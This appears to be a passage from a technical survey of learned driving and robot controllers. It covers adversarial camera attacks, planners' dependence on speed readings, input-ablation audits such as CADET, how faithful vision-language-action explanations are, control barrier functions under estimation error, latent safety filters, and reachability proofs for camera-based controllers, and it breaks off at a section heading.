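Cross-checks look for disagreement between inputs. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares three overlapping camera views and two successive moments. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, but it was trained on the same three kinds of attack, and the simulated attackers didn't know about the detector. A method trained only on normal images could not distinguish two of the three attacks from normal driving.

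Comparing camera images may not reveal an altered billboard, because every camera pointed at it records the same object. Lidar could still detect a pedestrian that the billboard causes the camera network to miss. The car would then need a rule or a trained component that acts on the disagreement between lidar and camera, since an unaffected sensor alone did not protect Transfuser.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

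All of these attacks took place in tests, where researchers choose the target, repeat the attempt and often know the network's internal details. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often anyone attacks cars on roads or robots in workplaces. By contrast, regulators have documented crashes in ordinary glare and fog. Someone who wants to cause a crash can also remove or cover a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of neural networks.

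If crash records showed no attacks, that would be weak evidence that none happen, because an investigator may not recognise an altered poster or may arrive after someone has removed it. The number of past attacks is also a poor guide to how much harm future ones could do. Many cars of one model run the same software, so a pattern that reliably fools one could fool the others too.

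## Measuring which inputs a controller depends on

An attack shows how much a controller's action can change when someone chooses the worst possible input. Developers also need to know which inputs the controller uses in ordinary driving. They can't learn this from a low error on recordings, because some planners closely match a human driver's path even when the camera images are blank.

### Good scores with blank cameras

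Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, demonstrated this on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore that researchers often use for open-loop evaluation. They altered either the camera images or the ego status given to VAD, an end-to-end model that receives both, and left the other input unchanged. They also trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives ego status and the route command but no images.

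| Planner and input | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate | Kerb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| VAD, speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

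With blank images, VAD's object detection score fell from 45.5 to 0, but its planned path was only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's. One reason is that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so its current motion predicts the next three seconds well. The ego status was also recorded during the human's drive, so it partly reflects what the human had already started to do. This can lead to causal confusion, as in the brake light example.

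Without images, VAD's average distance changed little, but its collision rate rose by about 60% and its kerb collision rate by half. The kerb measure, which Li and colleagues introduced, can also be misleading. VAD scored best on it when given a speed reading of zero, because a path that goes almost nowhere rarely reaches a kerb.

The images contained useful information, because a simple planner that Li and colleagues trained without ego status came within 0.55 metres of the human's path on average. When they added ego status, training converged much faster, and the network seemed to learn almost nothing useful from the images.

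Researchers still report distances on nuScenes. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.50 metres for a planner that receives ego status directly and 0.55 metres for one that doesn't. The second planner still receives the car's motion data at an earlier stage, so the 5-centimetre difference doesn't measure the planner's full dependence on that data.

### Driving from memory

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, leaves out the easiest scenes and checks a four-second path for collisions, road departures and progress. A planner that uses only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100 on it, far below the best camera-based planners. Yet the planner in *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) scored 91.1 without receiving the current scene as input.

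One study replaced a planner's camera input with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives past the same place. These features contain the road layout and crosswalks, but not the current traffic or the colour of the lights. The original planner scored 93.7 with its cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features.

When the planner stopped correctly at a red light, its ego status had usually shown that the car was already braking. The memory of a crosswalk ahead then led it to keep braking. The planner also drove more cautiously, especially where traffic tends to be dense, and four seconds leaves little time for a collision.

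The same replacement caused much larger losses on Bench2Drive, where the planner drives in closed loop on longer routes and its initial ego status doesn't indicate what a human driver was about to do. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a score like NAVSIM's tracked closed-loop results well, but a planner that can't detect the other cars can still score high on it.

### False speed readings

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested planners with false speed readings on both newer benchmarks. It compared VAD with the paper's own model, AdaptiveAD, which makes one plan from the scene and another mainly from the car's motion, then combines them.

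| Speed reading | VAD on NAVSIM | AdaptiveAD on NAVSIM | VAD on Bench2Drive | AdaptiveAD on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.2 | 86.4 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 78.5 | 84.6 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 67.9 | 76.6 | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 51.5 | 61.4 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 m/s | 22.1 | 30.7 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

A speed reading that was 50% too high nearly halved VAD's closed-loop score, while one that was 50% too low did little harm. A likely reason is that a planner that underestimates its speed plans a shorter path and so drives more slowly.

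AdaptiveAD is modestly more resilient than VAD, although Tang and colleagues describe it as markedly so. It kept a larger share of its score than VAD in every comparison except on Bench2Drive with a speed reading of half the true speed, where both kept about 93%. On nuScenes, a speed reading of zero made both systems' distances from the human's path about nine times as large, increasing VAD's from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and AdaptiveAD's from 0.47 to 4.08.

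*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model that explains its decisions in words. In tests on 120 recorded clips, removing the record of the car's recent motion shifted its planned position along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. In another 120 clips, with events such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about 12. The cameras had much more influence on the planned sideways position.

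Physics explains some of this dependence. A car at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres in three seconds if it keeps its speed, and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared shortens that by 9 metres. A false speed reading of zero can shorten the planned path by the whole 30 metres. Speed should therefore affect the plan more than the cameras do whenever nothing ahead requires hard braking. To test whether the model underuses its cameras, a tester needs scenes in which something visible should change the plan.

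### Removing one input at a time

Input ablation measures the influence of a single input by removing it. Many driving models turn their images into a list Q with one entry for each detected object, and plan a path from Q and the ego status e. The influence of object i is

r_i = ‖f(Q, e) − f_without_i(Q, e)‖

where f is the planner. This is observation dependence, with the object removed rather than altered. The tester runs the planner once and stores the path, replaces entry i with a blank, runs the planner again with everything else unchanged, and measures the distance between the two paths. Repeating this for 50 objects takes 51 runs.

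Suppose the planner slows behind a car and places its next three points 5, 8 and 9 metres ahead. Without the car, it places them at 5, 10 and 15 metres. The differences are 0, 2 and 6 metres, so r = √(0 + 4 + 36), or about 6.3 metres.

The result of replacing an input depends on the replacement. A speed of zero means that the car has stopped, not that the speed is unknown. If the camera images still show the car moving, the planner receives a combination that never occurred in training, and its plan may change because that combination is unfamiliar. Realistic replacements, such as an image with one pedestrian edited out or the modest camera displacements in LIBERO-RIG, reduce this problem.

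Removing inputs one at a time can miss the influence of redundant inputs. If two traffic lights at a junction are both red and the planner stops for either one, removing one light doesn't change what the planner does. The test therefore assigns both lights an influence of zero, although the car would drive on if both were missing. Testing pairs would reveal this, but 50 objects form 1,225 pairs and more than a million billion groups of all sizes.

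A large r_i also doesn't show whether the influence is appropriate. An irrelevant advertisement that moved the path by 6.3 metres would have the same r_i as the car ahead.

### Adding a test of physical relevance

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, try to separate proper from improper influence by asking whether an object could physically affect the car. Their method works on a trained planner without changing it. It first divides each object's influence by the largest in the frame:

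I_i = r_i / (largest r in the frame)

It then calculates a physical relevance between 0 and 1:

ρ_i = c_i × max(π_i, τ_i) × ω_i

Here c_i is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The overlap π_i measures how far the object, or its predicted movement, enters the corridor in which the car will drive. The urgency τ_i rises towards 1 as the time to a collision shrinks, and ω_i is a weight for the type of object, higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The combined score is

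score_i = I_i × (1 − ρ_i) × (1 + λσ_i)

where σ_i measures how much the object's influence varies between environments such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of that variation. When the audit has only a single frame, σ_i is unavailable and the last factor is 1. Any object with a relevance of at least 0.6 automatically scores 0. The method flags objects that score above 0.5.

Real recordings don't come with a list of a planner's shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two deliberate faults. It brakes for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. Applying the formula to the average values for each kind of object gives:

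| Object | Influence | Physical relevance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The billboard's average is low because it has no effect in rain or at night. Across the scenes, 95% of the objects that CADET flagged were real shortcuts (its precision), and it found 89% of all the shortcuts (its recall). The usual summary of the two is

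F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the shortcuts, but only 34% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.50. CADET did less well, at 0.61, on a planner that relied only weakly on its shortcuts.

### The masking test

Guo and colleagues then removed the flagged objects from the planner's list and ran the planner again. To test the effect, they added a new irrelevant object to each artificial scene and measured the plan's stability, with 1 meaning no change. Removing the flagged objects, which made up 13% of all objects, raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Removing every object with low physical relevance raised it to 0.99 but deleted 67% of the objects, most of which the planner had never relied on.

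The new object is important to the design because deleting the irrelevant objects and checking whether the plan changes may not test the mask. If the mask has already removed those objects, deleting them again does nothing, and the stability is exactly 1 whether or not the mask was any good.

An audit of SparseDrive, a publicly available driving model, used 81 frames of real driving data from nuScenes. Removing a physically relevant object changed the model's plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one. The first change is 9.5 times the second when calculated from the unrounded figures, which suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to the right objects.

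The most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average. Guo and colleagues correctly conclude that SparseDrive sometimes depends as heavily on an irrelevant object as on a relevant one. However, they compare the largest effect among about 40 irrelevant objects with the average effect of a relevant one, and the largest of 40 values can be high by chance.

Masking the flagged objects increased the average distance from the human's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues take this change of less than 0.1 metres as proof that the distance measure can't detect improper dependence. A simpler explanation is that the flagged objects hardly affected the path. The stability score also barely changed, from 0.887 to 0.896. On real frames, Guo and colleagues had to use the circular version of the test. Li and colleagues'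 test with blank images is much better evidence against the distance measure, because the planner had no view of the road.

### What geometry and detections leave out

CADET assumes that it can tell whether an object matters from the object's position, movement and type. The artificial scenes can't test this assumption, because their builders also classed objects as irrelevant largely because the objects were stationary and out of the car's path. The F1 of 0.92 shows that CADET finds shortcuts when that definition of irrelevance is right.

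An object can matter to a driving decision without being in the car's path. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active objects, which affect the car now, from dormant ones, which a single change within half a second could make active, and from distractors, which have no plausible effect. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant. CADET gives the same pedestrian a relevance of 0, because they don't overlap the car's corridor and have no defined time to collision. If the car slows slightly as a precaution and nothing else in the frame has more influence, CADET flags the pedestrian, and masking them cancels the slowdown.

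Dividing by the largest influence in the frame adds to this problem, because the most influential object always gets a score of 1, even if removing it moves the path by only a centimetre.

Classifying objects by relevance is hard even with detailed information about the scene. Chembu and colleagues gave a large language model camera images, maps and the position and speed of every road user, and asked it which objects affected the car. Human reviewers had to correct 46% of the resulting scene descriptions. Most corrections reclassified an object, typically from one that affected the car to a distractor.

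CADET's other weakness is that it relies on the planner's own detector. Suppose a pedestrian stands directly in the car's path, half hidden by rain, and the detector's confidence is 0.3. With a class weight of 1, the relevance can't exceed 0.3, which is too low for automatic protection. If the pedestrian has the largest influence in the frame, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7, and masking removes the pedestrian from the plan.

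A false speed estimate can do the same. Uber's software in Tempe repeatedly treated Elaine Herzberg as stationary and outside the car's lane. Given those data, CADET would have rated her relevance near zero and classed a strong reaction to her as a fault.

The audit of SparseDrive also covers only detected objects. A pedestrian the detector missed has no entry to remove, and neither does a building facade. Yet Guo and colleagues give a planner that slows near a particular facade as one example of the problem. For these reasons, the flags are more useful as a list of cases for an engineer to inspect than as a filter in a moving car.

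### When the explanation changes

If the reasons that Alpamayo-R1 and its successors generate for each plan were reliable, an engineer could read them to find out which inputs the model had used.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1, a model that produces an explanation along with a planned path, on 1,996 recorded scenes. Both work at NVIDIA, which developed the model. They ran each scene with clean images and with eight altered versions: four levels of noise, two of fog, one darker and one brighter. The explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. When it changed, the path deviated from the clean-image path by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

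The study defines deviation as the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points of the path, so the typical distance per point is much smaller. Dividing by √64, or 8, puts it at about 2.7 metres with a changed explanation and 0.5 metres with an unchanged one.

They also measure disagreement between two plans rather than error. Under the heaviest noise, the average distance from the human's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. In darkened images, 39% of the explanations changed, while the error rose by 0.05 metres.

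When the explanation changes, the plan has probably changed too, with a correlation of 0.53 across individual cases. This doesn't show that the explanation guided the plan, because noise that hides the car ahead could alter each separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also describe the link as correlational.

Chance may also contribute. The model uses random numbers to choose its words and to start its path. Each pair of runs began with the same random seed, but explanations of different lengths could use different numbers of random draws, so the paths would start from different values.

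When the researchers suppressed the explanation, the average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Writing an explanation therefore seems to help, but some of the benefit could come from the extra computation, regardless of what words the explanation contains.

A reader also couldn't tell from the explanations whether an image was corrupted, because the model described the lane ahead as clear in the same confident terms either way.

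### When good answers don't mean good paths

CausalDriveBench appears to show the opposite. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect in nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. They also measured how far each model's planned path was from the human driver's. Across the models, correct answers were only weakly correlated with path error (−0.1).

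UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth-smallest error, 1.31 metres, but answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a score below chance may partly reflect poor formatting. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the data are consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

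Both studies can be right because they compare different things. Priyadershi and Frtunikj asked whether a single model's words and path change together. Chembu and colleagues asked whether models that answer questions better also plan better. For example, fog could change Alpamayo's words and path together in every scene, even if Alpamayo answered questions worse than another model that drives equally well.

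Neither correlation shows whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the inputs that determined the path. Testing this requires changing the explanation while keeping the images the same, or removing the object the explanation names.

### Changing the reason or the scene

The design of these models allows them to produce a path that doesn't follow from the explanation. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that produces the path has access to the processed images, the car's recent motion and the explanation. It can therefore use information from the images that the explanation omits.

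Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanations with ones that called for contradictory behaviour. The model's path didn't change, but they tested only one scene. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* tested 120 clips and found that swapping the explanation changed the planned position along the road less than blanking the cameras did.

Changing the scene can also change a model's explanation with little change to its planned path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) gives an example from Alpamayo 1.5. The model first generated an explanation that the car was moving right because of a stopped truck. After an edit to the image, it generated an explanation that the car was moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The planned path stayed approximately the same, so at least one explanation was wrong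 about the car's direction.

Training a model to reason about causes doesn't necessarily solve this. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five vision-language models on accident videos to explain what would have prevented the accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. The training mainly made one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, more likely to stop. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% in cases that required stopping, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% in cases where it should have kept going.

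Next, Oh and Lee hid objects in the videos. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, but people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

An unfaithful explanation can still help an engineer form a hypothesis. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by inserting hazards into recorded scenes. When the hazard was a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation most often changed to keeping its distance from the car, which is what a driver does behind a moving car. The model may have detected the car but not that it was stationary. An engineer can check this by inserting the same car once stationary and once moving, and comparing the planned braking.

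## Safety filters and proofs when the state is only estimated

Input tests and explanations can help an engineer find a fault before a car goes on the road, but they don't stop the car from acting on a fault that nobody found. During operation, a safety filter checks each action the learned controller proposes and overrides it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Engineers can prove that some filters keep the machine safe however badly the controller behaves. But these proofs normally assume that the filter receives the true state, and a machine that works from camera images has only an estimate of it.

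### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state x a number h(x), and the states where h(x) is zero or more count as safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard condition. The machine may take an action u only if

rate of change of h under u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the machine never crosses into the unsafe states. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal k(x):

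minimise ‖u − k(x)‖², subject to the condition above

A proposal that meets the condition passes unchanged. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the controller arrives at its proposals.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The distance d to the obstacle would be a poor choice of h, because by the time d is nearly zero the brakes can't help. Ames and colleagues describe a better construction. The engineer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest margin that would remain if the machine started the manoeuvre now. For the car, this is the distance left after it stops:

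h = d − v²/12

If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/6). With α(h) equal to h per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 6(h/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second, stopping takes 33.3 metres. When the obstacle is 60 metres away, h is 26.7 and the filter lets the car cruise. At 48.3 metres, h is 15 and the car must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more. If the controller proposes cruising, the filter makes the car brake at 1.5 instead, but it doesn't change a proposal to brake at 4. At 33.3 metres, the filter allows only full braking.

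The proof also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. If ice reduces deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 66.7 metres, and the filter will intervene too late even with perfect sensing.

### What an error in distance does

Suppose the car's estimate of the distance is always 5 metres too long. When the obstacle is really 33.3 metres away, the car needs full braking, but the filter calculates h = 5 and accepts braking at 4.5 m/s². The estimated h can stay above zero until the car hits the obstacle, at up to 7.7 metres per second (28 km/h).

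The remedy is to reserve more distance. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.5 seconds before braking adds 10 metres to the 33.3, and a distance error of up to 5 metres adds another 5, for a total of 48.3 metres. If the car can see only 30 metres ahead, its speed has to satisfy

v²/12 + 0.5v + 5 ≤ 30

which allows 14.6 metres per second, or about 52 km/h.

This calculation assumes that an obstacle stands just beyond the visible range. A filter that considers only detected obstacles would set no limit on an apparently empty road. In the Tesla crashes where the software never detected the vehicle ahead, the error in the estimated distance was effectively infinite, so no reasonable margin would have covered it.

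### Measurement-robust barrier functions

Subtracting 5 metres is enough when only the distance is uncertain. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the idea to errors in any part of the state. A trained model estimates the state x̂ from a measurement y, such as a camera image, and a bound ε(y) limits how far x̂ can be from the true state. The filter then requires

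estimated rate of change of h ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + ε(y) × (A + B‖u‖)

The constants A and B limit how much the terms of the original condition can differ between neighbouring states. If an action passes this stricter test at x̂, it meets the original condition at every state within ε(y) of x̂, including the true one. Stronger actions need a larger margin because an error in the estimated state can also make the filter's prediction of the action's effect wrong. For example, swerving left is safe only if the obstacle is on the right. In the braking example, where the speed is known exactly, the correction is just to subtract ε from the measured distance.

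If ε is too large, no action passes the filter. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error allowable at each state. They also describe a relaxed filter that always returns an action because it can break the condition at a large penalty, but they acknowledge that this filter may not keep the machine safe. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a method for machines with limited brakes or motors. It keeps the estimated state inside a smaller set, chosen so that the true state is also safe and at least one permitted action always exists.

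Everything then depends on ε. Dean and colleagues derive it from the training data:

error at state x ≤ Lγ + σ/√n(x)

Here n(x) is the number of training examples within a distance γ of x, L reflects how smoothly images and states vary together, and σ reflects noise in the recorded states. If Lγ is 1 metre and σ is 10 metres, 100 nearby examples give a bound of 2 metres and 4 examples give 6 metres. With no nearby examples, there is no bound. A developer should therefore collect the most data where the filter can tolerate the least error.

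This formula counts training examples from similar states, whatever the images look like. A thousand clear-weather images of a car 50 metres ahead would give a small ε at 50 metres, but that bound would be false in fog. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that every measurement corresponds to exactly one state, which is not true of an image in which fog may or may not hide a car. The derivation also applies only to a simple method that averages the labels of similar training images, and extending it to a deep network would take further work.

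Dean and colleagues tested the measurement-robust filter on a simulated Segway, using a fixed virtual camera and 800 labelled images to estimate its position and tilt. From the same starting point, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the filter's assumed error bound of 0.2, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run. One run of each filter illustrates the mechanism but is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

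Conformal prediction is another way to get a bound, using errors on test data. For example, a developer can measure the error on 99 test images and take the 95th smallest as the bound. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error will exceed the bound with a probability of at most 5%. But if a controller processes 20 images a second, the error would exceed the bound about once a second on average. For a useful guarantee, the developer has to calibrate on whole runs instead of single images.

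*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a real ground vehicle, which it controls from onboard images. It uses calibrated error bounds that change with the state, and its guarantee also holds only while those bounds are valid.

### Filters learned from images

No simple formula gives the margin before a robot spills a bag of sweets. Latent safety filters replace the formula with trained networks. An encoder compresses the camera image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A world model, a network that predicts what happens next, calculates the next latent state z′ for each possible action a. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled failures, returns a negative number if the state is a failure. From these parts, training builds a score:

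Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

Q is the worst safety score the robot will reach if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If Q for the proposed action is above a threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest Q. This resembles the construction with an emergency manoeuvre, except that the robot also has to learn the manoeuvre. *AnySafe* (2025) also lets a user give the filter, after training, an image of what to avoid.

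These filters can handle hazards that nobody can write down as an equation, but they no longer come with a proof of safety, because the state, the dynamics and the definition of failure are all learned approximations. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that a classifier trained only to separate failures from everything else gives the filter little information about how close a failure is, so the filter can't compare the safety of different actions until a failure is about to happen.

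*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network to copy the corrections of a safety filter that uses a barrier function. The filter receives the true positions of moving obstacles in simulation, while the network receives only colour images. Like other controllers that copy a better-informed expert, the network can't learn to react to obstacles that its camera doesn't show.

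A filter can also be safe because it refuses almost everything. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters after calibrating them to accept the same share of hazardous actions. One filter used a 20-number latent state learned only from safety labels, and it refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Another filter used the latent state of a planner's world model. When the researchers divided that latent space into cells, almost every safe case shared a cell with a hazardous one. A filter can't distinguish cases that its encoder maps to the same latent state, so it must accept or refuse them together.

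### Heat and hidden rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested safety filters on a hazard that an ordinary camera doesn't show. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that received both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one that received only colour images failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

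A routine accuracy check would have given little warning. A simple classifier told safe from overheated wax with 87% accuracy using colour images and 97% using infrared. But most of the examples were safe, so a classifier could score well by usually answering "safe". When both classes counted equally, accuracy fell to 63% with colour images but was 98% with infrared. Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheated, while infrared removed 80%.

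The colour-only filter tended to take over before the wax overheated, but then chose an action that left the pan on the hotplate. In one example, its world model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter that received only colour images but also had to predict the infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't detect the temperature, and it intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. It had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but not when lifting was necessary. The controller in this test never lifted the pan, so even a filter that lifted it immediately would have scored 100%. In a kitchen, such a filter would often interrupt the cooking unnecessarily.

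Another experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle contains anything. When the bottle was full, the model that used only colour images assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

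Because the model was overconfident, Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose a stricter threshold for each filter, aiming to let through at most 12% of spills.

| Filter | Spills with a full bottle | Pours allowed with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 14% | 18% |
| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe in this test, but the colour-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours. It allowed nearly the same share of pours with a full bottle as with an empty one, which suggests that it could barely distinguish the two and refused most pours of either kind. The threshold is reliable only if future bottles and movements resemble those in the 50 trials used to set it.

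### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

A filter checks one action at a time during operation. Closed-loop verification tries to prove before deployment that a machine starting in any state in a given set will stay safe, even after thousands of actions by its controller. The usual method is reachability analysis, which calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach and checks whether that set includes any unsafe states.

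Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, is between 2.0 and 2.2 metres from the centre line, and is heading 4 to 5 degrees away from it. After one second it will be between 2.35 and 2.64 metres from the line. The interval has grown from 20 to 29 centimetres, and it grows further if the controller's steering is also uncertain. If the interval reaches the edge of the runway, the analysis is inconclusive, because the aircraft itself may never reach it.

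Analysing a controller that uses a camera also requires knowing which images it could receive in each state. No equation describes every image that looks like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there are no established methods for modelling the range of images a real system might encounter.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative model. The controller, TinyTaxiNet, estimates a Cessna's distance from the centre line and its heading error from a wing-camera image reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A simple rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The generative model takes the true distance and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation such as the position of the dashes on the centre line, and generates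 a matching image. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing verification tools to handle.

The team divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no chain of such steps starting from it leads off the runway.

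They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells were near the edge with the aircraft pointing outward, where it probably does leave the runway. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

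### What the taxiing proof assumes

These results hold only for images that the generative model can produce. The team trained it on 10,000 images from one 200-metre stretch of a runway in a flight simulator, so the proof does not cover snow, glare or a different runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the model often generated flawed images near the ends. Narrowing the range is reasonable if no real camera would produce such images, but it means that people judged which images the proof should cover.

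Strictly, the proof doesn't cover even most of the training images, because the generative model is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one the model could generate. Most were close, but that doesn't guarantee that the controller will handle them safely. Earlier work on the same task found sequences of image noise that made a network steer the aircraft off the runway. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the generative model doesn't produce that noise. Certified bounds against altered input could in principle cover the gap, but Katz and colleagues left combining them with the proof to future work.

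### Emergency braking

Later studies have tightened the calculations and improved the camera models. Analysing each step separately can combine worst-case errors from successive steps that could not occur together. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this problem by bounding several steps at once. In one taxiing test, analysing two steps together proved the aircraft safe where single-step analysis could not.

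In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the extra numbers and trained a model that draws exactly one image for each state. They also trained it to make the controller respond as it would to the real image. The range of safety margins the analysis had to cover was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an older generative model. In three simple control tasks, simulated runs with the new model stayed within 1% of runs with the actual camera images, relative to the range of each state variable. For a braking car, the deviation was 4.45%, only slightly better than the older model's 5.26%.

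A model with one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather, which are a large part of the problem on real roads. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) restore the extra numbers but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. In their main test, a simulated car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 metres per second, and has to stop before reaching it. They divide the starting states into 10,000 cells.

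| Camera model and analysis | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generative model, grey images, earlier analysis | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older generative model, grey images, new analysis | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New world model, colour images, new analysis | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new analysis decided every cell of the grey version, including the roughly 38% that the earlier analysis had left undecided. Much of the gain came from working backwards from the collision to show that the car couldn't get there from any of its reachable states. In the colour version, nearly all the undecided cells are ones the team has not yet analysed.

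More than a third of the cells are unsafe, but few of them are unsafe because of the controller. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation, it would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states even if it braked fully from the start.

The complete result uses the less faithful camera model. This older model gets the scene's average brightness right but loses its structure, scoring 0.45 on a structural similarity measure where 1 is perfect. The new world model scores 0.82 on colour images. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects either kind of model to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested their model on simulated images.

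A more accurate perception network can be harder to verify. In 10 GPU-hours, the team proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network that misjudged distances by 38 centimetres on average. They proved only 10 cells safe with a larger attention-based network that was off by 17 centimetres. A developer who needs a proof may have to accept a less accurate network. The convolutional network has 98,000 parameters and receives images of 32 by 32 pixels. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and uses several cameras, and nobody has verified a controller of that size in closed loop by these methods.

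### Bounding the error instead of drawing the image

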